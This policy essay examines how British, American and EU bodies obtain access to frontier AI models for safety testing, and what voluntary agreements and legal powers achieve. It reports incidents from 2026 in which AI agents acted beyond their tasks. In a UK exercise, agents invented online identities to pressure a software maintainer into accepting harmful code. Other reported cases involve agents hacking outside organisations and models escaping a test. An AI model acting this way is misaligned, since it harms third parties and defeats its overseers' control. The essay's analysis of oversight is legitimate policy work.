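The best rival explanation for the institute's decision not to name the models is that its methods were immature. It used a different attack on each model, so a ranking might have reflected differences in the attacks more than differences in the models. Its automated grading often didn't match human experts' judgments of which chemistry and biology answers were partly right. Agreement between the grader and the experts was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 among the experts. These were good reasons not to publish a ranking. But the institute could have named the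 models and warned readers against comparing them, so weak methods don't fully explain the decision.

The anonymity ended that November, when the institute named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its results, and by 2026 it was putting models' names in the titles of its reports. These named results allow a rough check for favouritism. The institute can download Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking anyone, but it needs consent to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models early. If dependence governed what it published, its reports should have treated those two companies more leniently.

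Dependence on goodwill did not soften what governments asked for. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber exercises had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* named both companies to a general audience.

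The institute also blamed itself for leaving the internet open, having no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and misconfiguring some instructions so that the task seemed impossible within its limits. It stressed that the developers' misuse filters were off and that customers could not buy the models in that form. But it added that its mistakes did not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. That addition weakens any suspicion that the institute was covering for the companies.

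Five weeks after the institute discovered the incident, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. The White House's request to withhold new models is a more likely cause than punishment, for which the timing is the only evidence. OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against the idea that institutes lose access when they criticize a company. The institute named one of OpenAI's models in August and published a critical report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November.

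However, the institute asked nothing of either developer in the August report. It addressed its lessons to itself and other evaluators, and said it would keep working closely with both companies. An institute can report its findings frankly and still be cautious about what it requests, which is what the goodwill argument concerns. Its October statement that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" is consistent with such caution, but a simpler explanation is that civil servants leave it to ministers to propose laws. After its first year, AISI described its tests as giving governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

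Dependence on goodwill may also explain why the institute does not issue pass or fail verdicts. It wrote in May 2024 that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", and later that its tests were not "government safety certificates". This policy does not simply favour developers, because it spares them the embarrassment of a fail but also denies them a pass they could advertise. A verdict also needs an agreed limit on risk, which Britain has not set. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first in a list of ten gaps. Immature testing methods also make verdicts difficult, because testers who fail to find a danger have not shown that it is absent.

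Developers' review of drafts is a likely place for any softening, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it. In 2024 the institute planned for an outside panel to review its publications alongside its own research directors and government experts. It did not list developers among the reviewers, although it was already sharing findings with them. No public draft shows a company changing a conclusion. The institute withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, so the critical reports it has published may not be typical.

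The administration stopped the American institute from publishing, so the institute's silence since June 2026 is not evidence of developers' influence.

### The British bill that did not appear

If ministers are cautious about making demands, that should show in legislation. Labour won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The previous Conservative government had been moving the same way, and in February 2024 its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced a case for targeted binding requirements on a few developers. Computer Weekly quoted the government's view that countries would want some binding measures if voluntary ones no longer matched the risk.

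Computing's *IT Essentials*, a column from early 2025, reports that ministers had planned a short bill for autumn 2024 that would require frontier developers to share their models with the institute. They delayed it twice, the second time until the summer, and a Labour source told the Guardian that it was "properly in the background". In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the bill had still not appeared, to the frustration of members of the House of Lords.

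Growth policy is one of several competing explanations. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the government sees AI as a key driver of the economy and wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment. The memoranda that ministers signed with developers in 2025 also discussed investment. A duty on a handful of American companies would hardly burden British start-ups, but ministers might have feared that those companies would invest elsewhere. That would also be dependence on developers' goodwill, but for investment rather than access to models, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

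Ministers might also have worried about products reaching Britain late. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The figure was 11% in the European Union, which has stricter rules. The gap between the two figures is small and could have other causes, and both measure customers' access to models rather than testers'.

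A column in Computing favours American pressure as the explanation for the bill's delays. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation there. The bill was delayed again that month. But ministers had already missed their autumn date before President Trump returned to office, so his administration cannot have caused the first delay. The column cites no document or witness linking the second delay to Washington.

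Immature test methods were a fair reason to wait in 2023, when the UK Government argued that it had to understand the technology better to make effective rules. They are a weaker reason to delay this bill, because a duty to share a model requires only somebody competent to receive it, even if the science of testing is unfinished.

A general preference for light regulation explains more. Governments of both parties have regulated AI through existing watchdogs, based on how people use it. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office rejected a "kill switch", an emergency power to shut down a rogue model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quoted the department's argument that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a reasonable objection to a shutdown power, but it does not apply to a right to test models.

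Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave other reasons in the autumn. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan thought Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. The argument also has no bearing on access to models that companies train in America.

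Narayan's remarks to Reuters in August come closest to linking voluntary access with the lack of a law. He said that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, and that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He was thus arguing for waiting partly because voluntary access was working, which is different from being afraid of losing it. A minister who thinks the arrangement works has no need to fear the companies, and by his reasoning a refusal to give access would make a law more likely.

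Something like that refusal came within weeks, when the White House asked developers to withhold models from Britain. The hold ended in October. According to Smith, the British government then quietly added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as energy and health. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require the companies to run tests, and sanction those that did not comply.

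Smith opposes the clause, and her account is an opinion piece. If it is broadly right, ministers were seeking compulsory powers over the same companies whose consent their testers still needed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence kept them quiet. The timing suggests that ministers learned from the September hold how fragile voluntary access was. But peers had already been pressing for new powers in the same bill, and AI agents had attacked government bodies in several countries, so the hold may have had little influence on the ministers' decision.

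The clause may also fall well short of the bill that Labour first planned. Smith explains that a developer could be covered as a critical supplier, for example when an energy company uses its model. A power that depends on such use might apply only after the model is released. On 18 November the MPs' report still listed a lack of statutory powers to access models.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the cyber bill but announced no separate bill on frontier AI. At the start of December 2026, more than two years after Labour's pledge, developers still had no legal duty to share a model with the institute before release.

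Dependence on developers' consent does not explain this history well by itself. The institute depended on developers throughout, while ministers promised a law, shelved it, and then sought a narrower power. Dependence could also have pushed ministers towards legislating, since the planned bill would have secured the access they feared losing. Growth policy and a preference for light regulation fit the record better, and American pressure may have reinforced them after January 2025. No public document or witness account appears to show that a minister dropped the bill to keep the institute's access.

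### Voluntary testing as an argument against state law

In the United States, developers have openly cited voluntary testing in arguments about legislation. This can lead to weaker rules even if the institute doesn't soften its own requests, because companies can use the tests as a reason for lawmakers to ask for less.

Suspicion that dependence on goodwill had softened governments' requests began with the timing of the US institute's first memoranda, which it announced in the same week of August 2024 that California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Sam Altman welcomed the testing and added that "it's important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Magazine. The remark reads naturally as a comment on California.

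He may have meant that, but he also wrote that America needed to keep leading, so he could have been comparing it with other countries. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took that view in Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, where he said he hoped the rest of the world would build on the arrangement. Anthropic was also interested in federal testing before the vote, and had called for an extra $15 million for NIST in 2023. It pushed for amendments to lighten California's SB 1047, and did not need an agreement with the institute to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill, but nothing public shows that the memoranda influenced him.

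A year later OpenAI made the argument explicitly. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter of 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI (2025) named the US institute as an example of such an agency when it publicised the letter the next day.

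Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that a state "simply cannot" carry out tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He was right that California could not match a federal agency's classified knowledge. But some requirements a state can impose, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, need no classified knowledge, and a federal test of a model's hacking skills does not replace them.

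The letter also set no minimum terms for the federal agreement. A developer could have met its state obligations by signing an agreement that the public could not read and that the developer could probably leave at will. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so it would have benefited immediately.

The proposal might have strengthened the institute in one respect. A developer that withdrew from testing would have lost its easy route to compliance in California, so the institute could have asked for more. The European option weakens this argument, because a company that had signed the code could leave the American agreement and still comply.

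California legislated anyway. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The letter therefore shows what OpenAI wanted, but not that OpenAI got it. It may have affected details of the California act, though there is no public evidence that it did.

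OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their positions after the incidents of 2026. Forkast, a trade publication, reported in September that OpenAI was backing California's mandates while asking Congress for compulsory national rules. Anthropic went further in a draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts described in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators.

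Anthropic's bill would still override some state laws, including those on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably soon cause a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. These conditions would be hard to meet, but a company that only wanted compliant testers would be unlikely to propose mandatory reviews.

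The clearest case of a government asking developers for less is the cut from 90 days to 30 in the executive order on frontier models. Ordinary lobbying is enough to explain that cut, and there is no sign that testers asked for less time because they feared losing access.

### What cooperation bought

Defenders of the voluntary approach would say that critics compare it with a law that did not exist. When Britain set up its institute in November 2023, no statute gave its testers a right to see an unreleased model. The government had no means of enforcing demands, but by cooperating it could gain knowledge it needed to write good rules later.

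Cooperation gave AISI access that outsiders would have struggled to get. The institute wrote in 2024 that working closely with developers gave it "privileged access to their development approaches" and let it support their safety decisions. For its August 2026 report, it could switch off the developers' misuse filters because it was, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". That report was the institute's most critical, even though it relied on the kind of access that is supposed to discourage criticism.

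Even a government that feels secure may also have reason to keep its demands modest. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says the institutes are valuable because they have national security information that developers lack, but warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing patchwork. A country that insisted on its own terms might get less useful testing than one that coordinated with its allies.

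This defence weakens with time. Ignorance was a good reason to cooperate first and legislate later, but by 2026 the government's institute had tested dozens of models. A July 2026 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praised the government institute's "world-class technical capacity" but found it disconnected from regulatory action. If the government gave up stronger demands to learn how to regulate, it has been slow to use what it learned.

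Like the critics, the defenders rely on the doubtful assumption that stricter demands would have lost Britain its access. Restraint was worthwhile only if that is true. In 2023 the companies refused the request for weights but kept cooperating, and in 2026 OpenAI kept sharing models after two critical reports. Neither case shows how a developer would respond to a demand for fixed testing periods or a say over release, because no government is known to have pressed such a demand.

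## What a legal right of access would change

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, demand access to the models for testing, and fine developers that refuse. The British and American institutes lack this power. The Commission exercises it through its AI Office. In the first four months after that date, the office sent formal demands for information, but it does not appear to have used the law to get access to a model.

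### From a request to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance talks. In a note on what would change in August, the European Commission called these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserved formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The next step is a formal request for documents or information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

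The office can then test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this only if the documents were insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the office is investigating "systemic risks" across the EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with chemical weapons or a loss of human control. The office therefore cannot test a model simply because it is new, whereas the UK institute can test any model if the developer consents.

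The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what testers may ask for, including model weights, source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a developer could not slow a test by limiting requests. It can also make the developer switch off logging. Developers must remove constraints that would materially impede the test, which presumably covers safeguards that hide what a model can do. British officials asked for weights in 2023 and gave up when the companies refused, but the Commission could demand them in a binding decision.

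Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). But the Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine. A company could launch a model and replace it before this process ends. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market sooner, if there is initial evidence that it has broken the AI Act.

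### Whether the power reaches unreleased models

The Act was written around products, and its definitions make it legally uncertain whether the Commission can test a model before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's powers apply to "providers", and under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, a provider develops a model and places it on the market. Read literally, that definition does not make a company the provider of a model it has not released, so the Commission could not ask to test that model.

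The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce a model's risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the law applied only from release. The power to keep a model off the market also supports this reading, although an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it implements. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

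The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the company later sells in Europe, since the Act can then cover how the company developed it, and weakest for a model that the company only uses internally. Before launch, though, the two can look identical, and a developer that wanted to resist could say it had not decided whether to release the model. Even if the Commission is right, it has to ask for access and have grounds for doing so, because the Act does not require developers to submit every new model for testing or to wait for the results.

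### What European bodies received in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK institute published its test results within a week. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but a question about whether it had access to Mythos went unanswered.

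The EU then sought access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered it in late May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but the two sides spent the summer negotiating the type and scope of that access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was by then also testing GPT-6 Astra.

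| Model | UK institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published results within a week of the announcement in April | No confirmed access |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested it | Obtained a version called GPT-5.5 Cyber in May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Had tested it by August | ENISA received it in September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | ENISA was testing it about a week after release |
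| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access at launch | No access for ENISA |

Britain plainly did better with voluntary access, but the table is a poor test of what a law can do. The Commission could not enforce the Act until August, and it was negotiating access for ENISA, not for its own AI Office. For most of the period, both Britain and the Commission were asking for voluntary access, and Britain had the advantage of an institute that had worked with the companies since 2023. ENISA got access within six weeks of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers, and the threat of fines may have helped. But the White House had eased its restrictions on foreign access to Mythos by then, which could equally explain the timing.

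The Commission first used the powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients.

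In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the story, added that the AI Office had sent both companies requests because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may well be the August requests, since both concern the same subjects. If the companies' answers are also insufficient, the office will have grounds to test a model.

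### What compulsion can secure

A law can fix when testers get a model, but the EU's AI Act does this only in part. The Commission sets a deadline for the handover and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons, but the deadline isn't tied to the model's release. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release without a legal right to do so, but had no way to insist on the same for Mythos 5.1. To close that gap, a British statute would have to guarantee testers a set number of days with a model before its release.

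Compulsion looks more useful for obtaining documents. The companies that received the copyright requests had also stayed out of the informal talks with the AI Office, so a voluntary approach had already failed with them. The UK institute has seen only the internal material that companies chose to show it. However, companies may not comply with a legal duty to disclose. Soares reported that OpenAI had not filed the report that the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

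A penalty changes the developer's calculation only if the developer expects to pay it. In Britain, Anthropic faced no penalty for leaving the institute out. The Commission's record under another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that it opens investigations early but is slow to impose fines. It opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta, among others, but the early ones produced no fines in the first year, according to Christoph. American pressure may slow it further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

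### What compulsion cannot easily secure

Much of the British institute's best work depended on company engineers who wanted it to succeed. They supplied versions of the models with the safeguards off and repaired flaws as testers found them. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, but an engineer who answers through a lawyer is much less useful than one who spends an afternoon fixing the testers' setup. Compulsion need not end this kind of help, since banks cooperate daily with supervisors who can punish them. The AI Office's preference for talking first suggests that it hopes for similar cooperation.

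A law also cannot give a regulator skill at elicitation. The AI Office added 38 staff in the summer, but Christoph judged that the unit overseeing the most capable models was small and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. He cited a report by the research group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. The UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, might well learn more through an ordinary connection to a model than an understaffed regulator would learn from the weights.

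The evidence on early warning is mixed. A duty to tell the Commission about a model in development gives the AI Office time to prepare, and the UK institute has no right to such notice. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But officials described those briefings as voluntary, and the missing report on the May incident shows that a voluntary call can sometimes inform officials when a legal duty to report does not.

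Jurisdiction is the hardest problem. According to European Commission guidance, the AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Europe's leverage over an American developer therefore comes from the developer's European sales, and it weakens when the model goes only to a few chosen partners. American law can also prevent access. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. An American export order in June then shut ENISA out, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). If the EU had fined Anthropic for withholding access at that point, it would have punished the company for obeying American law.

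In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain, but the request had no legal force. If British law had required access, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a good reason to decline, and the White House would have had to drop the request or impose a formal export control. This is probably the clearest difference a British statute would have made in 2026.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States

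The closest British equivalent to a right of access is the clause that, according to Smith, the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Like the AI Act, it might not apply to a model before release. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, and Labour's separate bill on frontier AI had still not appeared.

In the United States, Representative Obernolte's bill, which has cleared a House committee, would leave access voluntary. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's draft bill would make testing compulsory, but it would assign the regular reviews to registered outside evaluators.

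The administration is considering a narrower duty. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, told an interviewer in October that developers might have to report incidents, according to MeriTalk. The force must send its recommendations to the president by about 1 February. Incident reports would show the government what had already gone wrong, but would not let its testers look for problems first.

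The congressional elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for AI legislation, though perhaps not for a legal right of access. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He lists measures that might win such majorities, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but not a right for government testers to access models. He suggests funding the institute through a spending bill that the president could hardly veto. The money would give the institute more testers, but they would still need developers' permission to test models.

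### OpenAI's agreements with private evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four private organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. California had just sued the company, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that technology executives signed in September.

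Apollo will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will separately assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

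The access is deeper than any a government institute is publicly known to have been given voluntarily. Depending on the task, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They can also talk to the engineers responsible, and the access covers models still in training. On paper, this comes close to what the Commission can demand, and it includes willing help, which a law cannot easily secure. This is a considerable change for Apollo, which had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

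However, the evaluators are less independent than a government body. OpenAI chose them and announced what each would study, and it has announced nothing that would stop it from choosing others next time. A government institute also needs the company's consent for access, but it doesn't depend on the company to exist, and its ministers can propose a law if access ends. The four evaluators could answer that they plan to publish their findings, which the US institute has not been free to do since June.

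None of the agreements, as OpenAI describes them, provides for classified information. This matters little for these tasks, because studying whether a model deceives its developer doesn't require any. Judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent was new would be different, and the American agreements with developers allow government testers to do such work in classified settings.

The agreements could also make it harder for the Commission to find testers. Before it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, but each of the four would now have to explain its work for OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience of testing frontier models.
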